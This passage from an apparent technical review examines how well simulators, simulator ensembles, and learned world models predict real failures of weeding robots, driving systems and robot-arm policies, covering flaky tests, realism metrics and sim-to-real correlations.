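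The simulator was crude. It treated the wheels as plain cylinders and ignored friction with the ground. Its fields had at most three rows, up to 15 m long, while real rows are typically longer than 100 m. To make up for this, the researchers generated 80 different fields at random and ran each five times. A program checked whether the robot had weeded the rows in the right order, stayed inside the field, avoided collisions and stopped promptly after reporting an error. The robot failed in 48% of the 400 runs.

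The company recorded 23 failures in five half-day sessions, each with one or two hours of actual testing. Faults that also appeared in simulation caused 20 of them (87%). One fault in how the robot turned round at the end of a row accounted for 65% of the field failures and 75% of the simulated ones. It made the robot enter the wrong row, drive into the vegetables or leave the field. The company's engineers could not find a specific error to correct, so they rewrote the whole turning function.

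The company already owned this simulator but usually ran only one simulated field before going outdoors, and the faulty software had passed. The researchers found the fault by simulating a greater variety of fields with the same simplified physics.

The simulated tests also revealed a fault that the field tests had missed. The robot sometimes needed more than the 1.5 m allowed for turning at the edge of the field. Nobody had noticed this outdoors, where testers judged the robot's position by eye, but the simulator recorded its position to the centimetre. The company confirmed the problem and told its customers to leave more space.

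Two faults seen in the field did not appear in simulation because the simulator left out the conditions that caused them. In one, flaws in the camera image made the robot see a single marker stake as two, and the simulated images lacked those flaws. The other involved skidding, which the simulator could not reproduce because it did not model friction.

In the simulated runs, the robot also sometimes took several metres to line up with a row, leaving the first weeds standing. The original checks missed this fault, and the researchers added a check for it only after they learned of it from the field tests. They could apply the new check to the old runs because they had saved the robot's movements. The 87% includes this fault, so simulation alone would have given a somewhat lower figure.

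#### False alarms and failures nobody has seen yet

Some of the simulated failures were false alarms. A bug in the simulator's scripts often made the robot seem to stop too late after reporting an error. The robot also seemed to go too fast downhill, because the simulator did not model the braking effect of the motors. The researchers noticed this early and switched off the speed check, so a real speeding fault would have gone undetected.

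It can take a long time to establish that a failure is a false alarm. In two simulated runs, the robot drove past the end of a row as if it had not detected that the vegetables had stopped. Nothing similar had happened in the five field sessions, so a tester might reasonably have blamed the simulator, but the company later saw real robots do the same thing on rare occasions. Nobody has diagnosed the cause, so it remains unclear whether the simulated and real failures come from the same fault.

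The comparison does not show how often Oz fails in use. The simulated ground was probably rougher than most real fields, which would raise the 48% failure rate, and the field records count failures but not the rows the robot weeded. The researchers and the company jointly examined only a sample of the 192 failed runs, so some of the others may be false alarms with other causes. The evidence still led the company to move to a simpler simulator that was easier to maintain and a more varied set of tests.

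### How scarce paired results are

Such comparisons are unusual in driving research. Of the 235 studies in a 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 132 compared simulation directly with reality in some way. Only 34 measured a safety outcome, such as collisions or how close the car came to one, and eight reported how often the system passed, failed or had to disengage.

These groups overlap only partly, since a study can count collisions entirely in simulation. Going by the review's lists of references, 18 of the 34 studies with safety outcomes, and four of the eight with pass or disengagement rates, also compared simulation directly with reality.

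Many of the 132 direct comparisons did not involve driving. For instance, researchers can compare a simulated laser scan with a recorded one. Of the 235 studies, 55 used a reference in which the scene, the sensors and the control of the vehicle were all real. Fifty of these included experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware, and the other five used recordings.

The count of eight depends on how the reviewers sorted the measurements. They list the pedestrian study by Fremont and colleagues under collision rates rather than pass rates, even though it reports whether each run was safe. The number of studies with paired verdicts may therefore be somewhat higher than four. Anyone recounting will often lack the data, because 80% of the studies released no code, data or other material.

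Newer work has not settled the matter. The review lists *Closing Sim2Real Gaps* (2026), which used a full-size vehicle, among the four studies with both a direct comparison and pass or disengagement rates. A 2025 comparison of motion planning in simulation and on a real electric car measured speed, steering and path error instead. Those measurements can show where a simulator is wrong, but not whether the error changes the test's verdict. A car may stray 20 cm from its simulated path and get the same verdict, or brake a fraction of a second late and hit someone. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study with a small-scale vehicle as further evidence that only some simulated failures also occur on the physical machine.

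The review covers peer-reviewed papers in English from 2018 onwards, found through a single database, so it leaves out industry reports. Companies that operate driverless cars can compare simulated and real behaviour on a far larger scale than a university team with a hired track, and they may have unpublished evidence.

Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to build shared sets of paired runs that report all four combinations of simulated and real verdicts, so that false confidence and false alarms appear separately. They also ask researchers to separate routine scenarios from those close to the limit between pass and fail. A small difference in timing can change the verdict in a close case but rarely does in a routine one. If a simulator agreed with reality in 99% of routine scenarios but only 70% of close ones, a single combined figure would depend mostly on how many of each the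 researchers had included.

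## The same test run in different simulators, or repeated in one

Because paired runs on real vehicles are scarce, some researchers compare a simulator with a second simulator. If a car passes a test in one and fails it in the other, at least one result is wrong for the real car, assuming the real car would get the same result every time. If the results match, both may be right, or both may be wrong for the same reason. For example, two simulators that ignore standing water could both pass a car that would not brake in time in heavy rain.

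Suppose the real car would fail 100 of 1,000 scenarios. Each of two simulators reproduces 80% of these failures and shows false alarms in 10% of the other 900 scenarios. Either simulator alone reports 170 failures, of which 80 (47%) are real. If the two make their errors independently, they agree on about 73 failures, of which 64 (88%) are real. But engineers who act only on the shared failures miss 36 real ones, compared with 20 if they use one simulator. If the simulators make exactly the same errors, they agree on all 170 failures and the second adds no information. The engineers would need to test the real car to find out how independent the errors are.

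### A pedestrian-warning system in two simulators

*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) compared two commercial driving simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The system under test was PeVi, which warns a driver about pedestrians in or near an area in front of the car but does not brake. In every test, the car drove along a straight road while one pedestrian crossed from the right. The researchers left out buildings and shadows to keep the two scenes alike, but some differences remained. PreScan's pedestrian was a man who swung his arms, while Pro-SiVIC's was a woman who pumped hers like a sprinter.

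An evolutionary search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed. It tried to minimise three fitness functions:

- the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian
- the smallest distance between the pedestrian and the warning area
- the shortest time to collision, meaning the time until impact if both kept moving as they were.

The researchers ran 40 searches in each simulator, and each search produced ten tests, for 400 tests per simulator. They called a test critical if the car came within 1 m of the pedestrian or within 0.5 s of a collision. They counted a critical test as a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. All 800 tests were critical, with 229 violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. These totals were similar, but many of the results changed when the researchers ran each simulator's tests in the other one.

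| | PreScan's tests, rerun in Pro-SiVIC | Pro-SiVIC's tests, rerun in PreScan |
|---|---|---|
| **Original violations** | **229** | **236** |
| Still a violation | 78 (34.1%) | 212 (89.8%) |
| Still critical, but PeVi detected the pedestrian | 45 | 0 |
| No longer critical | 106 | 24 |
| **Original tests without a violation** | **171** | **164** |
| Became a violation | 38 | 0 |
| Still critical, and PeVi detected the pedestrian | 114 | 64 |
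| No longer critical | 19 | 100 |

A violation in PreScan was a weak predictor of a violation in Pro-SiVIC. Of the tests that produced violations in PreScan, 34% also did so in Pro-SiVIC, compared with 22% of the other PreScan tests. In the opposite direction, from Pro-SiVIC to PreScan, the verdicts matched in 376 of 400 tests.

The two directions can differ this much because they use different tests. Each set came from a search for close encounters in one simulator, and small differences in how the car or pedestrian moves can mean the encounter is no longer close in the other. This happened in 125 of PreScan's tests and 124 of Pro-SiVIC's, but 106 of the 125 had been violations, compared with 24 of the 124. PeVi's detection also changed in 83 of PreScan's tests that stayed critical, and in none of Pro-SiVIC's.

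Borg and colleagues could not isolate the cause, but they suggest the simulated pedestrian's movement, the simulated sensors and PeVi's own implementation as possible causes. The experiment included no real car, so the 89.8% does not show that PreScan is the more accurate simulator.

#### Conflicting diagnoses

The researchers also trained a decision tree on each simulator's tests to find the conditions that led to violations. In PreScan, the main condition was the car's speed, which was above 68 km/h in 181 of the 229 violations. In Pro-SiVIC, most violations involved a pedestrian moving faster than 1.17 m/s at an angle of more than about 100°. An engineer with only PreScan would probably have investigated how speed affects PeVi, while one with only Pro-SiVIC would probably have investigated the pedestrian's direction. In both simulators, however, every test at 72 km/h or more was a violation.

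The three fitness functions differed in how closely their values matched between simulators. The distance to the warning area changed by 1 m or less in about 87% of tests. The distance between the car and the pedestrian was also fairly consistent, although it changed by several metres in about 15% of tests. The time to collision changed by more than 3.5 s in 49% of Pro-SiVIC's tests and by at least 3.5 s in about 30% of PreScan's.

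The distances depend mainly on how the simulator moves the car and the pedestrian, but the time to collision also depends on how it models the sensor. PeVi records a time of 4 s if the sensor does not detect the pedestrian, or if the pedestrian stays far away. If one simulated sensor detects the pedestrian and the other does not, the recorded time can be 0.3 s for the first and 4 s for the second, even when the car and the pedestrian move the same way in both.

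Borg and colleagues recommend fitness functions that depend less on such components, and expect that dropping the time to collision would make the simulators agree more. They may be right, but the change would not necessarily bring either simulator closer to reality. In a real car, PeVi also relies on a sensor, so a measure that ignores the sensor could hide an important difference.

### Why a repeated test can end differently

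In the Pro-SiVIC experiment, PeVi missed about one in five of the simulator's messages. Borg and colleagues therefore ran each test 20 times and used the most common measurements. Without repeats, researchers can mistake variation within one simulator for a difference between two. If a test fails in 30% of its runs, two runs in the same simulator will have different results 42% of the time.

Repeating the same test in one driving simulator can give different results, even though a computer program given the same input should produce the same output. Many driving simulators run on game engines, whose makers care more about smooth pictures than exact repetition. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) describe several ways in which repeated runs can diverge in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*.

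One possible source of variation between repeated runs is that the computer divides the work among several processors, which may finish in a different order each time. The order matters because computers round numbers. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Rounding is repeatable if the order stays the same, so Chance and colleagues do not regard it as a cause in itself. Another possible source is the time step, which some game engines base on how long the last picture took to draw, so a busy computer may calculate a car's motion in fewer, larger steps.

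The researchers ran six tests 1,000 times each in the CARLA simulator with a fixed time step, and ran other programs to put load on the computer. In the worst case, after a car hit a pedestrian, the standard deviation of an actor's position reached 59 cm. In tests with only pedestrians, it stayed below a billionth of a millimetre. When the researchers kept the load at 75% or less and ignored everything after a collision, all six tests stayed within the researchers' 1 cm tolerance.

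Large deviations can be rare. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and the other three deviated by more than about 10 cm. Someone who ran that test ten times would have had a 97% chance of seeing no large deviation.

Chance and colleagues distinguish precision (how closely repeated runs match one another) from accuracy (how closely they match reality). A simulator that always gives a car too much grip can be perfectly precise and still produce the wrong test result every time.

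### How often the verdict changes

Runs that differ by a few centimetres may still give the same verdict. Software engineers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with nothing deliberately changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) call this *hard flakiness* in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They also define *soft flakiness* as the difference between the highest and lowest fitness values across repeated runs. If a car stops 1.2 m, 0.4 m and 0.9 m from a cyclist in three runs, the soft flakiness is 0.8 m. The test is hard flaky if the required gap is 0.5 m, but not if it is 0.3 m.

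In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each and found that 40 (31.3%) were potentially flaky. They counted a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any safety rule changed between runs. A scenario can therefore be flaky even if the car fails every run, for example by hitting one vehicle in one run and two in the next.

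In one scenario, the car reached a four-way junction at the same time as another car. Depending on the run, it got through safely, hit the other car, got stuck, or got stuck and then caused several collisions. In another scenario, a software bug made the car drive through a street barrier in every run. Its behaviour looked the same each time, but CARLA counted anywhere from zero to five collisions, so the fault was in the simulator's record.

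A later study by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a newer version of CARLA and found that 96 of 220 scenarios (43.6%) were flaky. The scenarios and the driving software had also changed, so the higher figure does not show that CARLA got worse. All 220 scenarios diverged to some extent when repeated, 217 of them within the first three observations, so the researchers suspect that the way CARLA sets up a scenario is the cause. Despite this divergence, 124 scenarios produced the same violations in all ten runs.

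In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only three of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The MetaDrive tests used different scenarios and driving software from the CARLA tests, so the results are only loosely comparable. But the MetaDrive results show that a driving simulator can repeat tests almost perfectly.

Amini and colleagues examined five combinations of simulator, driving software and test design, again running each test ten times. They checked up to four requirements per combination, and the table gives the figure for the flakiest requirement in each.

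| Simulator and driving software | Tests whose verdict changed |
|---|---|
| CARLA with its built-in driver | 16% |
| CARLA with Pylot, built from separate modules | 6% |
| CARLA with Transfuser, a single neural network | 40% |
| BeamNG with its built-in driver, in traffic | 74% |
| BeamNG with its built-in driver, alone on a one-lane road | 1% |

The last two rows use the same simulator and the same driver, so a single flakiness rate for BeamNG would mean little. The Transfuser figure comes from only 100 tests, compared with 1,000 for each of the others.

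#### What to do with a flaky test

Some researchers discard flaky tests, as *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports doing with the 1% to 5% of its cases that were flaky. Amini and colleagues watched repeated runs of 40 flaky tests and found a physically impossible event in only one, in which the streets disappeared. The rest showed unstable driving or small differences between otherwise normal runs. Some of these may point to real defects, which discarding all flaky tests could hide.

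Repeating tests exposes more failures. In 1,000 random tests of Pylot, the researchers found 19 violations of the required distance from other vehicles when they ran each test once, and 66 when they ran each one ten times and kept the worst result. The paper also reports that lane-keeping failures rose from 203 to 611 for CARLA's built-in driver, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that only 6% of that driver's lane-keeping verdicts changed between runs.

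Keeping the worst of ten runs is useful for finding faults but not for estimating a failure rate. A test that fails in 10% of runs has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten. The share of runs that fail is a better estimate, though a rough one with only ten runs. If three of the ten fail, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

Even a precise estimate of that share applies only to the simulator. Real runs also vary, as the track tests with the pedestrian dummy showed, but because of things like launch timing and light. The order in which processors finish their work doesn't model either of these. Engineers can add realistic variation on purpose, for instance by drawing the pedestrian's walking speed from measured data, and fix the random seed so that they can repeat the run. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) makes a similar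 distinction between randomness in an algorithm and variation caused by the infrastructure that runs it. A seed controls the algorithm's randomness but may not control variation from the infrastructure.

Repeating tests takes a lot of time, so testers may want to repeat only the tests that need it. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict soft flakiness from a single run, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 82% to 96% in the three combinations they tried. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest checking a simulator before the main experiment by running at least 30 scenarios ten times each. At five minutes per run, 30 scenarios take about 25 hours.

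### Using several simulators together

Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, propose testing a car in two general-purpose simulators, which they call *digital siblings*, and reporting a failure only when it appears in both. They intended this for companies that cannot afford a *digital twin*, a simulator built to copy one particular vehicle.

Biagiola and colleagues used two simulators, Udacity and BeamNG, to test three neural networks that keep a car in its lane. Their method searches for difficult roads in each simulator separately, then runs each simulator's roads in the other. It groups similar tests and combines the results into a joint probability of failure for each group. Together, the two simulators predicted failures in a digital twin of a 1:16 scale model car better than either did alone.

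The twin is also a simulator, so this result shows that two general simulators can approximate a more specialised one, but not how well they predict failures on a road. The Donkey Car experiments showed that a physical model car can fail tests that its simulated copy passes.

The sibling simulators are searched separately, so either search can spend hours refining a failure that the other simulator will not reproduce. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) addresses this with MultiSim, which runs every candidate road in several simulators during the search and favours roads on which the car fails in all of them. In one example from the paper, the same network kept its lane on a 70-metre road with three bends in Udacity, but left it in BeamNG and in Donkey, the model car's simulator.

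The researchers called a failure valid if it did not depend on the simulator. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in one simulator. The small gain over digital siblings depended on which two simulators were paired. MultiSim was more efficient than the siblings with BeamNG and Donkey, but less efficient with BeamNG and Udacity. "Valid" means only that the failure also occurs in other simulators, so a failure caused by an error common to all of them would still count as a valid failure of the car.

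Both methods are designed to reduce false alarms, but requiring simulators to agree can also discard real failures that only one of them reproduces, as in the example with 100 real failures. Engineers can limit this loss by treating disagreements as candidates for a track test.

#### A cheap simulator and a detailed one

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between simulators to save computing time. Its tool, of the same name, divides a search between a simple simulator and a detailed one. The simple simulator typically gives the driving software the exact positions of other road users and uses simple equations for the car's motion. The detailed simulator models more of the physics and, in some tests, the sensors. In the experiments, runs in the simple simulator were 1.8 to 4 times faster.

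The researchers first ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator. The verdicts agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and 62.3% for another, FrenetiX. Nearly all this agreement was on passes. Both simulators showed a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, so most failures appeared in only one simulator. The paper is inconsistent about which type of error the lower-fidelity simulator made more often. Its text describes mostly missed failures, but its precision and recall figures imply that false alarms were more common.

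SimFusion trains a classifier on these paired runs to predict whether the two simulators will agree on a new scenario. If the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, the scenario runs in the less detailed simulator; otherwise it runs in the more detailed one. The researchers then checked the reported failures in the more detailed simulator.

In the same search time, SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search in the detailed simulator alone, and made 31% fewer runs in that simulator during the search. Collecting the paired runs for Autoware Mini took another 7.4 hours, but engineers can spread that time over later searches.

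The classifier may account for only part of SimFusion's gain. SimFusion's advantage over choosing the simulator at random was 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. For FrenetiX, SimFusion found an average of about 44 failures per search, compared with about 16 for the detailed simulator alone. If the 22% refers to the number of failures, random choice would have found about 36, so most of the gain would have come from mixing the simulators, not from the classifier.

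The passes are less reliable. Sorokin and colleagues used the detailed simulator to rerun a sample of tests that had passed in the less detailed one. In the emergency-braking scenario, 20% failed for Autoware Mini and 16% for FrenetiX. These are false passes relative to the detailed simulator, which may itself not match how a real car behaves. SimFusion is therefore better suited to finding many failures quickly than to showing that few remain.

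## Simulated images, generated worlds and the ranking of robot policies

A simulated street can look real to a person and still be too easy or too hard for a neural network. Researchers can check for this without a paired drive by running the same detector on a real image and a simulated copy of it.

A simulated copy can differ from the real scene in two ways, which *Self-Supervised Real-to-Sim Scene Generation* (2020) calls the appearance gap and the content gap. The *appearance gap* covers differences in texture, colour, lighting and reflectance, such as a simulated bin that is too shiny. It can reasonably include sensor noise as well. The *content gap* covers differences in the number of objects and their types, positions, poses and sizes, such as a simulated street that lacks the real street's bins.

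### The same detector on real and simulated images

In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues ran two vehicle detectors, a small and a large version of YOLOv8, on five KITTI driving videos and on Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates the same videos frame by frame in a game engine. They scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses vehicles or reports vehicles that are not there. The table gives the small detector's scores.

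| Video | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| Forest road | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Crowded urban area | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Highway | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Busy junction, camera mostly still | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Urban road and busy junction | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The simulation got the easiest and hardest videos right, but it moved the junction with the mostly still camera from fourth place to second.

Some of the differences came from the labels rather than the images. In the crowded urban video, the real images had 2,898 labelled vehicles and the simulated ones had 5,327. The human annotators left out many partly hidden cars, while the simulator labelled even cars that a person could hardly see. This partly explains why the large detector seemed to report far more non-existent vehicles in the real images (3,028 against 913) and to miss far more vehicles in the simulated ones (1,681 against 345).

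A detector can also get similar scores on real and simulated images while making different errors. On the forest road, the large detector scored 0.86 on the real images and 0.88 on the simulated ones, but it made 1,022 false detections on the real images and only 267 on the simulated ones. The researchers looked at the images and found that many objects in the real video were missing from the copy. For example, one real frame shows at least five cars, but its copy shows three.

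Fokkinga and colleagues also built their own simulation of a junction in Eindhoven, in dry and rainy weather, by day and by night. They thought it looked realistic to the human eye. Darkness alone lowered the small detector's score from 0.67 to 0.64 on real images, but from 0.55 to 0.36 on simulated ones. Rain at night lowered the real score further, to 0.53, while the simulated score stayed about the same, at 0.38. Testers with only the simulation would have overestimated the effect of darkness and underestimated the added effect of rain at night. But the real scores come from only 60 frames per condition, so differences in traffic may explain some of the apparent effect of rain.

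### Why realistic images can still mislead

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is a common measure of realism. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and FID compares the average and spread of these numbers between a set of real images and a set of generated ones. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. FID does not compare individual real images with their generated copies, so it cannot show whether a particular car is in the right place.

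In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) recreated recorded drives through two South Korean districts in a simulator, then used an image-generating model to make the simulated pictures look like photographs. This lowered the FID from 101.3 to 12.7. They also ran three detectors, trained on real images, on each version of the same scenes. The scores are mean average precision, as percentages.

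| Detector | Real images | Simulated images | Simulated images made realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |

The FID fell by 87%, but the detectors regained only 15% to 27% of the score they had lost in simulation.

Part of the remaining loss comes from the content gap. Lim and colleagues replaced each recorded vehicle with the closest match from a library of 3D models, and the corners of the simulated vehicles were on average 0.57 m away from the real ones. They scored the detectors against the real positions, so a detector could locate a simulated car perfectly and still lose points, even if the car's paintwork were more realistic.

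Making images more realistic can damage their content. For example, a generative network may remove small rocks from pictures of Mars. Lim and colleagues tried one method that achieved an FID of 22.1 but lost thin details such as lane markings. Another method, SDEdit, preserved the road layout closely, but its images still looked simulated and had an FID of 57.2. SDEdit's images would probably be better for testing lane keeping, despite their worse FID.

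Realism scores for lidar, which records its surroundings as a cloud of points, can mislead in the same way. Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, describe their entry in a competition that scored simulated lidar scans of two real junctions for realism. They divided the space around the sensor into small cells and matched each cell's share of points to its share in real scans. About 29% of the points came from the simulated scene, and they scattered the rest at random within the cells. For a junction in Hannover, this raised the realism score from 0.589 to 0.947. Real scans score 0.949 when compared with other real scans. The score depends on where points fall overall, so it can be nearly perfect even if no individual car has the right shape.

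The simulations the organisers supplied also had a large content gap, because they contained no walking pedestrians and lacked much of a real street's clutter. On real scans from the other junction, in Los Angeles, two thirds of the detector's confident pedestrian detections were things like bollards, bins and shrubs. Testing in the simulation could not have revealed this mistake, because the simulated street had none of these objects.

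Image scores are more informative when the simulated scene already has the right content. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) examined images from NeRFs, which reconstruct a scene from recordings and can then render it from new viewpoints. When the images had better FID scores, a detector's results on them agreed more closely with its results on the real ones. The objects and their positions came from the recordings, so most of the remaining differences were probably in appearance.

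### World models and actions missing from the recordings

Some researchers now replace the hand-built simulator with a *world model*, a neural network that generates the next image from the previous images and the system's latest action. It learns from recordings, so nobody has to build the streets or write equations for friction. But a world model that generates only video has no list of objects and positions, so testers can't look up the correct answer. They face the oracle problem again, because a person or another AI model has to watch the video and decide what happened.

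The recordings also contain only the actions that somebody took. If a world model learns from 10,000 recorded approaches to a pedestrian, and the driver braked every time, it can reproduce all of them by always showing a car that stops, whatever action it receives. When a faulty driving system then fails to brake, the video may still show the car stopping, which gives false confidence in the system. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this the *action-coverage gap*. The recordings support a world model's predictions only where the tested system's actions overlap with the recorded ones, and a system's worst mistakes are often actions that careful drivers never took.

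Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured the problem with robot arms. They altered the actions in recordings of successful tasks, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object early, then ran the altered actions in a conventional simulator to see which ones failed. On one set of tasks, a published world model gave 79% of the 484 confirmed failures a value in the upper half of its success scale and was no better than chance at telling failures from successes.

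Xu and colleagues then trained the model further on altered actions and their true outcomes. The 79% fell to 30%, although it averaged 38% over four such training runs. But the model also rated more of the successes as failures, 38% instead of about 31%.

A world model can be inaccurate even if it rarely predicts success for a failing action. On another set of tasks, the published model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated more than 99% of successes as failures.

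World models vary a lot in how often they show a task succeeding when it should fail. *MiraBench* (2026) made changes that should have caused a task to fail. One model still showed success in 60% of its clips, another in 38% and a third in none, with about 30 clips per model.

#### Five levels of evidence

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for world models used in testing. To reach a level, a world model must also meet all the levels below it.

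| Level | What developers have to show |
|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The video is coherent and stable. This alone supports no claim about test results. |
| L1: action-robust | Different actions produce correspondingly different videos. |
| L2: envelope-declared | Under stated conditions, and for a stated length of time, the generated world reacts as the real one would. The simulator detects and refuses anything outside these limits. |
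| L3: failure-attributable | Testers can tell whether a failure came from the world model or from the system under test. |
| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Within the stated limits, measurements show that good results in simulation go with good results in reality. |

The researchers applied the lower levels to two driving world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). For each of 400 clips, they commanded a manoeuvre, such as a curve to the left, and had the world model generate a video of it. Another neural network then estimated the car's path from the video.

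| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video (FVD, lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest time with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's images were closer to real ones, but Epona followed the commands better. Vista's lead is small on FVD, a version of FID for video, but larger on a related measure that is more sensitive to motion, where it scored 51.6 against Epona's 86.1 (lower is better). The 1.8 m limit is half the width of a lane.

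These time limits can be too short even for a simple braking test. The car in the earlier example needed 3 s to stop from 15 m/s, so it would still be moving at 8.4 m/s at Vista's 1.6 s limit. Epona's 3.2 s limit is just long enough for the stop, but both models were poor at following commands to start or stop.

Comparing two models can show that image quality and command-following sometimes diverge, but not how often. This comparison was also slightly uneven, because Oefinger and colleagues used published videos for Vista and generated Epona's themselves. The network that estimated the paths had an average error of 0.77 m on real clips, which is much smaller than the difference between the two models.

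A generated video can follow a command exactly and still show the wrong motion. For example, a car told to take a wet bend at high speed should not stay on the path if a real car would skid. L2 requires a comparison with real motion to catch such errors, but the experiment did not include one. It also did not test whether either model could detect and refuse unfamiliar situations. The researchers present the ladder as a first proposal and say that nobody has yet tested whether its levels are sufficient or in the right order.

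### Ranking robot policies

The top level, L4, depends on a correlation between simulated and real results. Robotics researchers have measured this correlation by running several policies both in simulation and on real robots. The *Pearson correlation* is 1 if the points on a graph of simulated against real scores lie on a rising straight line, and about 0 if there is no linear relationship. The *Spearman correlation* is calculated the same way, but from ranks instead of scores, so it is 1 if simulated and real results put the policies in the same order.

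*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general-purpose policies in a world model trained on recordings of real robot arms. Each run started from the first camera images of a real trial in RoboArena, a benchmark that ranks policies by their performance on physical robots. The policy then chose actions and the world model generated the resulting images for 30 s. GPT-4o scored frames from the video on a scale from 0 to 5.

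Over 4,186 runs, the policies' scores correlated strongly with the RoboArena leaderboard (Pearson 0.989, Spearman 0.970). Swapping two neighbours in otherwise identical rankings of eight gives a Spearman correlation of 0.976, so the order was almost perfect. The runs took only 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

The correlation depends somewhat on the scoring. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the Pearson correlation was 0.944. When the researchers counted only successes and failures, the Spearman correlation fell to 0.922. On about 100 runs, GPT-4o's scores averaged about one point higher than people's, and it sometimes scored a run as a success when nothing in the scene had changed. If a judge overrates every policy by the same amount, the correlation does not change.

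Objects in the videos sometimes fell apart or changed shape when the robot touched them. To avoid blaming the policy for this, the scale gives 3 or 4 points to a run in which the world model breaks down during contact. This probably improves the ranking, but part of the score then reflects whether the robot reached the right object, not whether it could have finished the task.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft and a mine tunnel. The scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard, so the new backgrounds hardly changed the ranking inside the world model. However, the leaderboard comes from trials in the original places, so the result does not show how the policies would rank in a real mine.

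In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller world model for each task, using about 600 recorded episodes that one person could collect in six hours. They compared simulated and real results on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate and sweeping a pile into a tray. They tested four kinds of policy, including versions saved partway through training, from 20 starting configurations per task. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly on all four tasks, though the policies tended to score slightly higher in simulation on every task except pushing the block.

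Some features of this experiment make a strong correlation easier to get. The starting configurations came from the same distribution as the world model's training data, so the results are weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. Including partly trained policies, which are often much worse than finished ones, widens the range of scores. The real-world scores are also imprecise. In a pass-or-fail task, 14 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate from 46% to 88%.

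#### What a high correlation leaves open

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still get their success rates wrong. Suppose four policies succeed in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of real trials, but in 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of simulated ones. The linear and rank correlations are both exactly 1, yet the weakest policy's simulated success rate is more than twice its real one. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests policies for surgical robots, therefore also uses the *mean bias error*, the average of the simulated success rates minus the real ones. In this example it is 15 percentage points. A few paired real trials of each policy would help correct such an error.

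A high correlation does not guarantee that the best policy ranks first. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two world models with a conventional robot simulator, using eight policies that succeeded in 29.3% to 85.0% of the conventional runs. Success rates in one of the world models had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with those in the conventional simulator. The three best policies had success rates of 79%, 82% and 85% in the conventional simulator but 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7% in this world model, so the best policy ranked last of the three.

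Weak policies can look too good instead. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a world model that often showed the task as completed after a failed grasp. According to the line fitted to its results, a policy with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. The reference was again a conventional simulator, not a physical robot.

The correlation also depends on how much the policies' real success rates differ. Suppose a simulator's success rates are typically wrong by about 5 percentage points, at random in either direction. If eight policies have real success rates of 10%, 20%, and so on up to 80%, the Pearson correlation is about 0.98. If their real rates are 60%, 61%, and so on up to 67%, the same errors reduce it to about 0.42. Developers who compare successive versions of one policy often have to detect differences this small.

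RoboWorld's 4,186 runs make each policy's score fairly precise, but the precision of the 0.989 correlation also depends on the number of policies, which is eight. If these were a random sample, the correlation's 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.94 to 0.998. The agreement is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but it applies to policies that differ from one another about as much as these eight do.

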